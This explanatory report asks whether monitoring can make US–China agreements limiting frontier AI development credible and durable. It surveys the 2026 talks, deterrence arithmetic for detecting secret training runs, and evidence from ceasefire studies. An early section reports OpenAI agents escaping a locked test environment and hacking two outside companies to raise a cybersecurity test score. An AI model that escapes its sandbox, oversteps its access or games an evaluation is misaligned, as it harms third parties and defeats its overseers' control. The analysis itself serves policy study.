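# Can AI monitoring make international agreements on AI development credible and durable?

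## What these agreements would cover and where talks stand

International agreements on AI development are promises between states to report, limit or stop the building of the most capable AI systems. Most exist only as proposals. By early December 2026, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, had agreed to discuss the risks, to set up a line for warning each other of serious incidents and, according to the United States, to keep humans involved in military decisions. They have not agreed to limit what either country may build. Many people inside the AI companies want the means for stronger agreements, but every stronger proposal faces the same difficulty, which is that a state that limits its own development wants to know whether its rival is doing the same.

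### Frontier models and the case for limits

A frontier model is an AI system that is among the most capable available. It is a very large set of numbers, which the developer sets through a training run. Software gives the model text, images or program code, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce that error. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a program, and the software makes the approaches that succeeded more likely. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce outputs.

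Training and inference both take compute, the amount of calculation, which engineers count in elementary operations (FLOP). Suppose a training run needs 10^26 operations. An AI chip, a processor specialised for this arithmetic, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a single chip would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,000 years. Thirty thousand chips at full speed would finish in under six weeks. (Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so developers need more chips or more time.) People who design agreements tend to start with hardware because a very large run needs a building full of chips and a power supply to match, which an outsider might notice. But inference uses the same chips, so an outsider cannot tell from the building alone which kind of work the chips are doing.

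People cite several dangers from AI, which call for different agreements. One is loss of control. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step direction, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training. Another danger is misuse. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, suggested to the UN Security Council in September that governments begin by banning the use of AI to make biological weapons. Military use worries both the US and Chinese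 governments, especially where AI might influence decisions about nuclear weapons. Developers also expect to automate AI research itself, which could speed up progress until nobody can oversee it. A telephone line between capitals helps with an escaped agent but does very little about automated research, and the people who most fear automated research are the ones asking for limits.

### From an incident line to a halt

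The proposals fall on a rough scale, according to how much freedom a state gives up.

- With an incident channel, each side promises to warn the other when one of its AI systems causes serious harm or slips out of control. This restrains nobody. A party breaks the promise by keeping quiet, and the other side finds out only if the incident comes to light some other way.
- Advance notice goes a step further: before a training run above an agreed amount of compute begins, the state tells the others where it will happen and how large it will be. A data centre that a party has reported under an agreement is a declared site; any other is undeclared.
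- A cap forbids training runs above a ceiling. The other parties then need figures from the declared sites, and some assurance that no large undeclared ones exist.
- Rules on which models may be used reach into inference as well. A state might permit only models that have passed agreed safety tests, at least for sensitive work such as AI research.
- Under a halt, nobody trains a more capable model until the parties agree to resume. In strict versions large groups of chips shut down altogether.

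Checking does not get steadily harder down this list. If a data centre is supposed to be shut down and it draws power, something is clearly wrong, but a site that may run one model and not another looks the same from outside whichever it runs. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm Amodo, gives examples of what a state might have to prove: that certain chops do only inference, that a company's internal research uses a specific model that has passed its tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. Amodo builds verification equipment, so it has an interest in finding verification feasible. Its engineers admit that they need companies and governments to tell them which claims matter most.

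The reward for cheating grows as agreements become stricter. Hiding an incident saves a state some embarrassment, while secretly training models during a halt may leave it alone at the frontier of AI development.

### Credible, durable, and checked by whom

An agreement is credible if each side expects the other to comply. It is durable if it survives temptation, disputes, changes of government and new technology. An agreement can be credible without being durable, since two presidents may reasonably believe each other and both be out of office three years later. A commitment problem often undermines credibility. Both sides prefer the deal, but at least one will later gain by breaking it, so the other does not believe its promise. Some agreements bring in a guarantor, an outside party that promises to uphold the terms and act against whoever breaks them, but it is hard to think of a candidate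 for an agreement between the United States and China.

Monitoring, verification and enforcement are separate activities. Monitoring means collecting information about what a party is doing. If two states have capped training runs, for example, an inspector might record the electricity use of a declared site. Verification means using that information to judge whether the party is keeping the rules, here whether the site hosted a forbidden run. Enforcement is what the other side does to a party it has found in breach. Even good records lead to disputes if the parties have not agreed how to interpret them, and finding a breach changes little if nobody will act on it. In a mutual agreement, each state is both inspector and inspected, so it must be ready to grant at home whatever access it demands abroad.

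"AI monitoring" can mean monitoring the development of AI, which a person could in principle do by reading an electricity meter. It can also mean monitoring done by AI systems, which need not involve AI development. For instance, software could search satellite images of a ceasefire line for moving tanks. Both senses apply when an AI system reads a data centre's records to judge whether its owner has kept an agreement about AI.

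### The developers' statement of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. The blogger thezvi, who reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the number of signatories at 1,224 and said that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement as companies.

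The signatories write that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and they see a real risk that capabilities will outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Society may need the option to buy time, but every company and country is under heavy competitive pressure not to slow down alone. So the signatories ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that deliberate pacing would require (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026), though they do not yet ask anyone to slow down.

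Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, does not seem to accept the claim that nobody can slow down alone. In a September interview, covered in Hong Kong by 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, he blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face break-in and said that the labs could slow their research at any time. Altman gave this view some support that week when he told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. But the signatories have a long wait in mind, and pausing after an alarming accident is much easier than standing still for a year while a competitor catches up. Roytburg raises a more awkward point for the signatories, which is that a few rich companies can most easily meet extensive testing and verification requirements.

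At least one member of Congress, Josh Gottheimer, has backed the statement. His office announced his support on 4 August, when the statement had more than 1,300 signatures (*Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026).

### The US–China talks of 2026

Washington and Beijing had tried to talk about AI once before, when their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel was not durable. It lasted less than a year and did not continue after the administration changed in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the two governments' institutions, attributes this mainly to staffing: generalist diplomats and White House security officials ran the channel,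 and no body with technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them had a stake in it. A new president might well have dropped a better-staffed channel too.

The next attempt began at the May 2026 summit in Beijing, where the United States and China agreed to launch new talks on AI safety, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Beijing announced the talks as a formal result of the summit, but Asia Society noted some time later that Washington had issued no parallel statement.

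By September the Americans were the ones making proposals. Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's state visit and suggested that the two countries set up a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI and as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In public, however, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and on the morning of his meeting with Xi he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is".

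The two governments nevertheless reached an agreement of a few sentences at that summit. They set up a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round due in November, and agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. Nobody explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose, as Berkowitz (2026) immediately pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House also announced that both sides would now call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese government's text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints beside the American one, uses "AI" in the same places.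 The difference is trivial, but it suggests that the two governments have some way to go before they agree on a definition of a training run.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

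Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026, carrying a Reuters report). A Russian-language report by the Chinese state agency Xinhua, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), has Xi saying more broadly that the two countries should coordinate more closely, prevent AI risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control. By 28 November neither side had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It would be difficult to check in any case, because a foreign government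 would have little evidence of whether an officer had weighed a decision or merely clicked through it.

None of these arrangements provides for verification or enforcement. Erica Lonergan made this point about the September agreement two weeks before Shenzhen, in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026). She declines to call it arms control because it would neither restrain AI innovation in either country nor alter the balance between them. She treats the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation. Her description fits the Shenzhen statement equally well. The two governments have agreed to build the lowest step on the scale above, the incident channel, and have added a declaration about military conduct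 that doesn't quite fit on the scale.

The talks may still be useful. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that governments should get into the habit of talking before anything goes badly wrong. A government that reports its own accidents honestly also gives the other side some reason to listen to its later promises. It is harder to see who would carry out anything more ambitious. Asia Society finds that in both the United States and China, the people who know how to test frontier models are not the ones with authority. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has more expertise in testing these models than any other part of the government, but it relies on voluntary arrangements with companies and cannot block a release. An executive order of June 2026 encourages, but does not require, developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to the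 most capable models before release. In China, many agencies claim a role, but none is clearly empowered to evaluate models. Asia Society expects that at least one to two years of work would lead to technical exchanges and narrow measures on cybersecurity and biological misuse, and would cover loss of control only in an optimistic case.

The rivalry has continued during the talks. Washington tightened its chip export rules in the week of the Shenzhen summit, and Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) lists AI chips among the large disputes that the meeting left unresolved. But the two presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Their next meeting, the fourth of the year, is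 due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue.

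## Calculating when a party would keep the agreement

Suppose the United States and China went further than an incident channel and agreed to cap training runs. Each government would have to keep asking whether complying served it better than secretly breaking the cap. Political scientists and cryptographers have studied versions of this question for decades. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how good the monitoring would have to be, though in some cases no monitoring is good enough.

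### Why knowing everything may not help

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why rational governments sometimes fight when war is so costly that there should nearly always be a settlement both sides prefer. One answer is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has good reason to bluff about them. Monitoring can help with this. Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem, which can arise even between states that understand each other's strength and motives perfectly.

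He illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back at no risk to himself, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff to enforce the peace, though, each has good reason not to trust the other to keep it.

Shifts in power often make agreements between states hard to keep. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) showed that large, rapid shifts explain several kinds of war that had seemed different. In a simplified version of his model, two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would destroy a fifth of it. Each now has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 40 to each of them (half of 80), and both would do better with an even split, worth 50. But one state is growing, and soon its chance of winning will be 80%. It could then get 64 by fighting, so it would not accept less, leaving the other with 36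 at most. If the declining state cares mainly about the long run, it does better to fight now for 40. If its rival's chance were going to rise only to 70%, the declining state could still get 44 later and would keep the peace.

Nobody in this example is ignorant of anything. A perfect monitor could count every tank and the declining state would still attack, because it has no reason to think that its rival will honour an even split once the balance has changed. Fearon sees some of this in 1914. Russia might have wished to promise Austria and Germany that it would show restraint in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had every reason to push harder, and Austria would have had to put up with it. (He doubts that this fear produced the war by itself.)

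Fearon also mentions that a rising state can avoid this problem by limiting the sources of its new strength. It may want to, since doing so weakens the other side's reason to strike first. A cap on AI training runs would be a limit of this kind. Monitoring can help both sides see that the balance of power is not shifting, though it cannot make a state keep its word after a shift has happened.

AI might tip the balance of power very suddenly, however. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies Fearon's argument to AI, estimates a greater than 50% chance that the first state to develop superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that no other country could constrain it. That state could then abandon its earlier agreements without penalty. The figure is a guess, but the commitment problem arises even if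 governments only find the outcome plausible. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), which discusses a possible US–China agreement to declare large training runs, concludes that a state that expects its lead to become decisive has little reason to accept monitoring, and that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

### When cheating stops paying

Assume that both states have signed anyway. Let G be what a party gains by cheating undetected, C what it loses if the other side catches it, and p the probability of detection. Both G and C are relative to simply complying, which counts as zero. On average, then, cheating is worth

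(1 − p)G − pC

and it does not pay when this is negative, which means when

p > G/(G + C).

If G = 10 and C = 50, the threshold is 10/60, or about 17%, so inspectors could miss four breaches in five and still deter cheating. The units are arbitrary because only the ratio of G to C matters. If a secret training run would bring a decisive lead, so that G = 500, and the penalty stayed the same, the threshold would rise to 500/550, or about 91%. Inspectors would then have to miss fewer than one breach in ten to deter cheating.

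A heavier penalty would lower the threshold, but C would have to reach 2,500 to bring it back to 17%, and it is hard to think of a sanction that severe. A decisive lead would also tend to shrink C, because the leader would have less to fear from others. With G = 500 and C = 5, inspectors would need to detect 99% of breaches.

This condition reflects an old idea in arms control. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless it also fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recounts that Iklé went on to distinguish "restorative" measures, which return the military situation to what it was before the agreement, from punitive ones, which leave the violator worse off than it was then. If the other side will only restore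 the balance, the cheater can reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the notation above, C is then zero and the threshold is 100%. This slightly understates C, because a party that valued the agreement loses something when it collapses. But if the only penalty for a secret training run is that the other side resumes training too, C may be small.

A treaty can be weak on both p and C. Thielmann (2010), in *New START Verification*, gives the naval treaties between the world wars as an example. The treaties limited warship tonnage but included no reliable way to check it, and the other parties lacked the resolve to enforce the limits. As a result, Japan and Germany built ships well over their allowance.

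### Whether the cheater keeps what it gained

Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, proposes a system for monitoring data centres in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The paper uses a slightly different condition, under which a state will not cheat if the probability of detection (p) times the cost of getting caught (C) exceeds the expected gain (G), or pC > G.

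Cankaya takes the idea from *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2009), a cryptography paper on how parties that distrust each other can carry out a computation together. The paper's "covert adversary" is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught, which Aumann and Lindell think describes much of business and diplomacy. Under their definition of security, if a party's strategy would let it cheat successfully with some probability, the honest parties must catch it with at least that probability multiplied by a "deterrence factor". Users choose a factor that suits their case.

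The condition p > G/(G + C) assumes that detection wipes out the gain. If the cheater keeps G even when caught, and loses C as well, the condition becomes pC > G, or p > G/C, which is less optimistic. With G = 10 and C = 50, the required detection probability rises only from 17% to 20%. With G = 500 and the same C, it would have to be 1,000%, so no monitoring could deter the cheater. Aumann and Lindell have a definition for each situation. Under one, the cheater learns the other parties' secrets even if they catch it; under a stronger one, it learns nothing if caught. They compare the weaker deterrence to letting a bank robber keep the money after an arrest.

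Real cases probably fall in between. If a cheater keeps a share k of its gain after detection, the threshold becomes G/((1 − k)G + C). For small gains, this barely changes the threshold. But with G = 500 and C = 50, a cheater that keeps only a tenth of its gain breaks even when caught, so even certain detection would not deter it. A state caught training a forbidden model would very likely keep some of its gain, since people can copy the model file and the engineers would remember what they had learned. When the gain is this large, taking it away may matter more than raising the detection rate by a few percentage points.

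### Detection in time

Paul Nitze, a senior US defence official during the Cold War, built this concern into his standard of effective verification, which Mittelsteadt (2021) quotes in *AI Verification*. If the other side exceeds the treaty's limits in any militarily significant way, the inspecting party must detect this early enough to respond and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". In other words, k should be close to zero. The standard does not require detecting every breach, which would be hopeless. In *The New START Verification Regime*, Gottemoeller (2020) restates the test as a requirement to detect cheating before the cheater gains a strategic advantage. She helped negotiate New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

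For a cap on training runs, the deadline probably falls before the run ends. If inspectors discover a forbidden run only after the state has trained and copied the model, they have provided what Daley calls "information, not a warning". So p in the compliance condition should be the chance of detecting the run while a response would still work, which may be much lower than the chance of ever detecting it.

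Suppose a forbidden run takes six weeks and the monitors have a 20% chance of noticing it in any given week. The chance that they notice it before it ends is 1 − 0.8^6, or 74%. If the governments need two weeks to confirm the finding and act on it, the monitors must notice the run in the first four weeks, and the chance falls to 59%. That is plenty when G = 10 but far too little when G = 500. To reach 91% within four weeks, the monitors would need a 45% chance of noticing the run each week. Governments could get part of the same improvement without new equipment by deciding faster.

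### How many records to check

A large data centre produces more records than anyone could examine closely. Cankaya expects a verification system to screen millions of pieces of AI work a day, and that is with sparse sampling. Fortunately, random samples can reveal a lot. If a fraction f of the records is illicit, one random check misses with probability 1 − f, and n checks all miss with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one illicit record is therefore

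1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 0.1% of the records are illicit, 3,000 random checks find at least one with about 95% probability. The formula does not include the total number of records, so 3,000 checks work about as well on a billion records as on a million. At the same 0.1% rate, about 180 checks reach the 17% threshold and about 2,400 reach 91%. The second case takes only about thirteen times as many checks, although the gain from cheating is fifty times larger.

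Cankaya thinks covert cheaters are far less costly to defend against than open attackers, because a covert cheater has to escape detection every time. Arms inspectors already rely on random choice. Under New START, Gottemoeller explains, the visiting team picked at random which missile to examine, because examining every missile would have disrupted the base for too long and put secrets at risk.

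The formula depends on some generous assumptions. If only one record in 10,000 is illicit, 3,000 checks have just a 26% chance of finding one, though a state that cheats this sparingly presumably gains less too. If inspectors recognise only half the illicit records they check, the original 95% chance of detection falls to about 78%. Work at an undeclared site leaves no records in the sample, so no number of checks will find it.

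### False alarms

More checks also produce more mistakes. Suppose a system checks a million records a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones, or about 1,000. If ten of the million records are real breaches and the system detects 90% of them, it flags nine breaches, so fewer than 1% of all its flags are real. The share is this low because honest records outnumber breaches by about 100,000 to one.

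A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. With the same error rates, it would cut the 1,000 false flags to about one and keep eight of the nine true ones. But independence is hard to achieve, because the second check may well flag the same unusual but innocent programs that the first did, unless it uses a different kind of evidence.

False alarms weaken deterrence in two ways. First, Cankaya observes that a cheater who can plausibly dismiss an anomaly as a malfunction has less to fear from detection, which amounts to a lower C. A cheater might even provoke false alarms to hide a real breach among them. Second, an inspecting party that treats every technical fault as a deliberate violation makes compliance less attractive and will soon wreck the agreement. If it wrongly punishes a compliant party with probability q, compliance is worth −qC instead of zero,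 and the threshold becomes (G + qC)/(G + C). With G = 10, C = 50 and a 10% chance of wrongful punishment, inspectors need to detect 25% of breaches instead of 17%.

Better proof of cheating would strengthen deterrence. *Calling Out Cheaters*, a follow-up to Aumann and Lindell's work, describes a method that gives an honest party who detects cheating a certificate it can publish to convince outsiders. Nobody can forge a certificate to frame an innocent party. The paper argues that even a low detection rate would then be enough to discourage cheating, because cheaters would fear public humiliation or legal consequences. Evidence about a data centre will rarely be as clear, but any record that third countries can check for themselves would help deter cheating for the same reason.

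### What the calculation leaves out

The compliance condition treats cheating as a single decision, but states deal with each other for years, and future dealings can raise C considerably. If an agreement is worth 5 a year to a party, and the party values each year at 90% of the one before, the agreement's future is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. Losing the agreement would by itself make C = 50 in the first example. Fearon points out that repetition cannot help the gunslingers, since a dead man cannot retaliate. The prospect of future dealings may therefore discourage small violations, but it offers little protection against one that settles the contest permanently.

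Domestic politics can also change the calculation. Fearon deliberately treats each state as a single actor, but Powell describes a case where this assumption fails. A faction in power may choose war because victory would help it stay in office, even though the country as a whole would do better with a settlement. A military agency or an AI company could similarly gain from a secret training run while the rest of the country suffered most of the consequences. Domestic opponents may also defeat an agreement that both governments would have kept. Daley expects them to use any remaining doubt about compliance to demand stricter verification, which requires more intrusive access and so renews the fear of spying.

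Governments also act on what they believe G to be, and nobody knows in advance what a new frontier model will be worth. With C = 50 and a 40% chance of detection, the condition holds for any party that values cheating at less than about 33. A government that expects to gain 10 will comply, while one that expects to gain 500 will cheat, even if the secret model turns out to be a disappointment. Beliefs about how decisive an AI lead would be therefore matter almost as much as the monitoring.

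The same goes for p. Mittelsteadt notes that verification that falls short of Nitze's standard can still discourage a cheater who is unsure how likely it is to be caught. But Cankaya warns that a state could secretly test its methods on a replica of the monitoring system and attempt only those that worked. It might then know its chances of being caught better than the inspectors do.

Finally, some parties are not covert adversaries. A government that is about to leave the agreement has little reason to fear exposure. Another may believe, in Iklé's words, that it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the response. For both, C is close to zero, so even excellent monitoring will not stop the breach, though it may give the other side time to prepare.

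## What studies say makes ceasefires and peace settlements last

Governments that have just fought each other face a severe commitment problem, yet they still sign ceasefires, and some last for decades. There have been enough cases since 1945 for political scientists to look for patterns in which ones held. No comparable record exists for agreements on AI, so anyone who wants numbers on whether monitoring or outside guarantees keep enemies to their word has to start with these cases. The research is encouraging, though less so than its best-known results suggest.

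### Forty-eight ceasefires

Those results come from *Scraps of Paper* (2003) and the book *Peace Time* (2004), both by Page Fortna, a political scientist at Columbia University. Her data cover 48 ceasefires in interstate wars that ended from 1946 to 1997, according to *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War* (Charap, Haberman and colleagues, 2025), which reviews this literature for the research organisation RAND.

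In these studies, researchers record how long each peace lasted, or that it was still holding when the data ended. They then use a statistical model to estimate whether the risk of a new war at any given time was lower where the agreement included a particular feature, such as a demilitarised zone, after allowing for other factors that affect the risk. Fortna allows for factors including the two sides' history of conflict and their types of government.

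She argues that an agreement can give each side more to lose by attacking again, reduce its uncertainty about the other's intentions, and keep accidents from turning into wars. In her sample, another war was less likely after stronger agreements. Sceptics reply that only governments already committed to peace sign strong agreements, and that they would have kept the peace anyway.

Forty-eight cases is a small sample, especially when divided by device. If six in ten ceasefires held regardless of what the agreement contained, five agreements with a given device would all hold by chance about 8% of the time (0.6^5). Agreements also tend to combine several devices, which makes it hard to tell which one helped the ceasefire last. Fortna warns about both problems.

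### What each device seems to do

Demilitarised zones, strips of land that neither army may enter, have one of the clearest records of helping peace last. Fortna found that peace almost always lasted where a zone kept the troops at least two kilometres apart, as it did after the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras. Peace broke down in every case with only a limited or partial zone. After the 1965 ceasefire between India and Pakistan, some troops stood less than 30 yards from each other, and the fighting resumed. A wide zone makes attack harder because the attacker has to cross it and loses surprise. It also leaves fewer nervous soldiers within range of each other. Michaela Mattes, who studied 125 territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995, also found that such zones helped.

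Peace tended to be unstable after armies withdrew to their pre-war lines. Israel, for example, left the Sinai after the 1956 war and later fought Egypt again. But peace lasted in every case where one side gave up land it had held before the war, as when China pulled back a further 20 km from its pre-war line with India in 1962. A painful concession is better evidence of peaceful intentions than a return to the old positions, but few governments will make one. Fortna adds that deadly enemies can rarely agree on such a withdrawal without also settling the underlying dispute.

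Precise wording reduces uncertainty. Fortna found that more specific agreements lasted longer, though she measured specificity by the length of the text, which is crude. An exact ceasefire line makes it harder for one side to creep forward. Violence fell between India and Pakistan, and between Israel and Syria, after they marked out their lines in detail.

Inspections and observers also address uncertainty. Only about a quarter of the agreements in Fortna's data included measures for sharing information about military activities or regulating them, too few for her to draw a conclusion, but Mattes found that mutual military inspections helped. Charap and colleagues report that researchers consistently link outside observers to better results, although they disagree about how much of the improvement the observers cause. Observers can expose a side cheating for military advantage or establish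 that a shooting was an accident. By confirming a government's complaint, they can also give that government an alternative to shooting back. Poor monitoring may be harmful, however. A side that thinks the observers are biased may lose faith in the ceasefire itself, and a side considering a return to war may break the rules on purpose to see how everyone reacts.

Joint commissions, in which representatives of both sides meet to settle disputes, seem to be the most useful device for dealing with accidents. Fortna found that peace lasted longer with them. She also found a higher risk of war where negotiations continued under an outside mediator, and gives Cyprus and the war between Armenia and Azerbaijan as examples. Mediators presumably stay longest where the dispute is furthest from a solution, so this does not show that they cause wars.

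Peacekeepers are harder to classify, because they may be armed troops or observers, and a 2024 study for the United Nations listed 30 kinds of mission. In a January 2025 article about the new ceasefire in Gaza for the political science site Good Authority, Fortna wrote that peacekeeping can reduce the risk of another war by 80%. If a peace had a 5% chance of collapsing each month, an 80% reduction would lower that to 1% and raise the chance of surviving a year from 54% to 89%. Fortna's *Does peacekeeping work* recounts that earlier researchers disagreed about the effect. Hartzell, Hoddie and Rothchild found that outside involvement after civil wars made peace last substantially longer, while Dubey, using different data and more sophisticated statistics, found no significant effect.

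Lightly armed peacekeepers could hardly stop a large army, so much of any effect they have must come from something other than force. A government that accepts them shows publicly that it means to keep the peace, and if it later expels them, others will notice. Peacekeepers seem to be much less effective if they were already in place when an earlier peace collapsed.

Explicit guarantees by outside powers are so rare after wars between states that we can learn little about them from statistics. Charap and colleagues think they may help, and give a few examples. In 1975 the United States promised Israel "remedial action" if Egypt violated their ceasefire. In 1831 and 1839, five European powers, including Prussia, guaranteed Belgium's independence and neutrality. Peace lasted for 75 years, until Germany, Prussia's successor, invaded in 1914. Britain went to war to uphold its promise, but the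 promise had not deterred the invasion.

### Guarantees, power-sharing and monitoring in civil wars

The theory of guarantees comes mainly from research on civil wars. Of 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990, 17 led to formal peace negotiations, and in all but one of these the parties drafted at least a ceasefire. But many civil war agreements later fail, and Barbara Walter explained why in *Committing to Peace* (2002). Two states can each withdraw behind a border, but the parties to a civil war have to live in the same country afterwards, and the rebels usually have to give up their weapons. Once disarmed, the rebels depend on the government's goodwill, so the two sides may not dare to carry out an agreement even if both like its terms.

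Walter's solution is a guarantor, an outside power that promises to protect the parties while they disarm. Her theory implies that negotiations tend to succeed with such a promise and fail without one. But the promise has its own commitment problem, because the parties must believe that the guarantor would use force to protect them. A guarantor with its own interests in the country is more believable, though perhaps less impartial.

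Other researchers have studied how a settlement's own terms can protect the parties. Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie argue that peace lasts longer when the parties share power in several ways at once, such as through seats in government, posts in the army and control of territory. With a share of the army, the rebels no longer have to rely entirely on the government's word. Madhav Joshi and his co-authors argue that parties are more likely to carry out what they signed when the agreement includes safeguards such as verification and dispute resolution.

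Most ceasefires are much simpler than these settlements. *Understanding Ceasefires* (Bara, Clayton and Rustad, 2021) counts more than 2,000 ceasefires in civil conflicts between 1989 and 2020, ranging from verbal promises to detailed written agreements. About 70% of them have no provisions for monitoring or verification. Some of these are pauses of a few days to let aid through, which would hardly justify a monitoring mission. Since most ceasefires lack these provisions, studies of how monitoring works draw on a fairly small and unusual minority.

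*The Logic of Ceasefires in Civil War*, by Clayton and Sticher, sorts written ceasefires from 1990 to 2019 into three classes. A cessation of hostilities is little more than a promise to stop shooting. A preliminary ceasefire adds ways of securing compliance, such as monitoring, and a definitive ceasefire also commits the parties to disarm as part of a political settlement. In the main statistical model, which covers 190 ceasefires, a ceasefire ends when battle deaths pass a threshold or the parties replace it with a new one.

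In the appendix to Sticher's *Ceasefires as bargaining instruments in intrastate conflicts* (2021), monitoring had a coefficient of −0.828 among ceasefires that were not definitive, meaning it multiplied the risk of ending at any given time by e^−0.828, or 0.44. If a ceasefire without monitoring had a 5% chance of ending each month, monitoring would cut this to 2.2% and raise its chance of lasting a year from 54% to 77%. Peacekeepers made no detectable difference, in contrast to Fortna's 80%. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Fortna measured the return of war, while Clayton and Sticher measured the end of a particular ceasefire.

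Results also depend on how much violence counts as failure. If a single battle death counts, almost 70% of cessations of hostilities fail within three months, as do half of preliminary ceasefires and 30% of definitive ones. But Bara and colleagues point out that a ceasefire can serve its purpose even if some violence continues.

### Hard cases and easy cases

Monitors do not go to ceasefires at random, so comparing ceasefires with and without them can give a badly wrong estimate of their effect. In a hypothetical set of 200 ceasefires, half are hard cases and half are easy. Without monitors, 60% of the hard ones and 20% of the easy ones would collapse, and monitors halve the risk in both groups. If monitors go to 80 hard cases and 20 easy ones, 26% of the monitored ceasefires collapse, against 28% of the rest, so monitors seem to make almost no difference. If they go to 20 hard cases and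 80 easy ones instead, the figures are 14% and 52%, and monitors seem to cut the risk by nearly three-quarters.

The remedy is to compare cases of similar difficulty, which Fortna tries to do by accounting for a war's "degree of difficulty". In *Peace Time*, she also examines which wars lead to strong agreements, and finds that states usually put more effort into peace where it is hardest to keep. If so, a simple comparison of strong and weak agreements would make the strong ones look less effective than they are.

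But she can only control for what she can measure. Two governments that privately want peace may sign a strong agreement and keep the peace for the same reason, and the peace will then appear in the model as an effect of the agreement. Charap and colleagues answer that neither government can observe the other's political will, so goodwill alone cannot reassure them, whereas an agreement that requires sacrifices might. This is a good argument that agreements could matter, but it doesn't show how much of the measured effect is real.

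Clayton and Sticher's data contain a likely example of the problem. The relationship between monitoring and survival reverses among definitive ceasefires. Monitored ones were about 1.8 times as likely to end at any given time as unmonitored ones (the two relevant coefficients, −0.828 and 1.416, add up to 0.588). Sticher suggests that parties write monitoring into the ceasefire when they expect trouble, and otherwise leave it to a general committee under the peace agreement. That seems more plausible than monitoring causing ceasefires to fail, but designers who accept this explanation should be equally ready to suspect selection when monitored ceasefires last longer.

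### When outsiders impose the peace

Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, used Fortna's own data on wars between states and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They accept that monitoring and penalties can help enemies cooperate, but argue that a government will go back to war if it expects to win better terms. This is especially likely when outside powers have pushed both sides into a ceasefire. Such pressure may stop the fighting on terms that do not match what each side expected to gain by continuing, and it usually fades. The growing state in Powell's model, for example, might accept an even split while a great power pressed it to, but would have little reason to do so afterwards.

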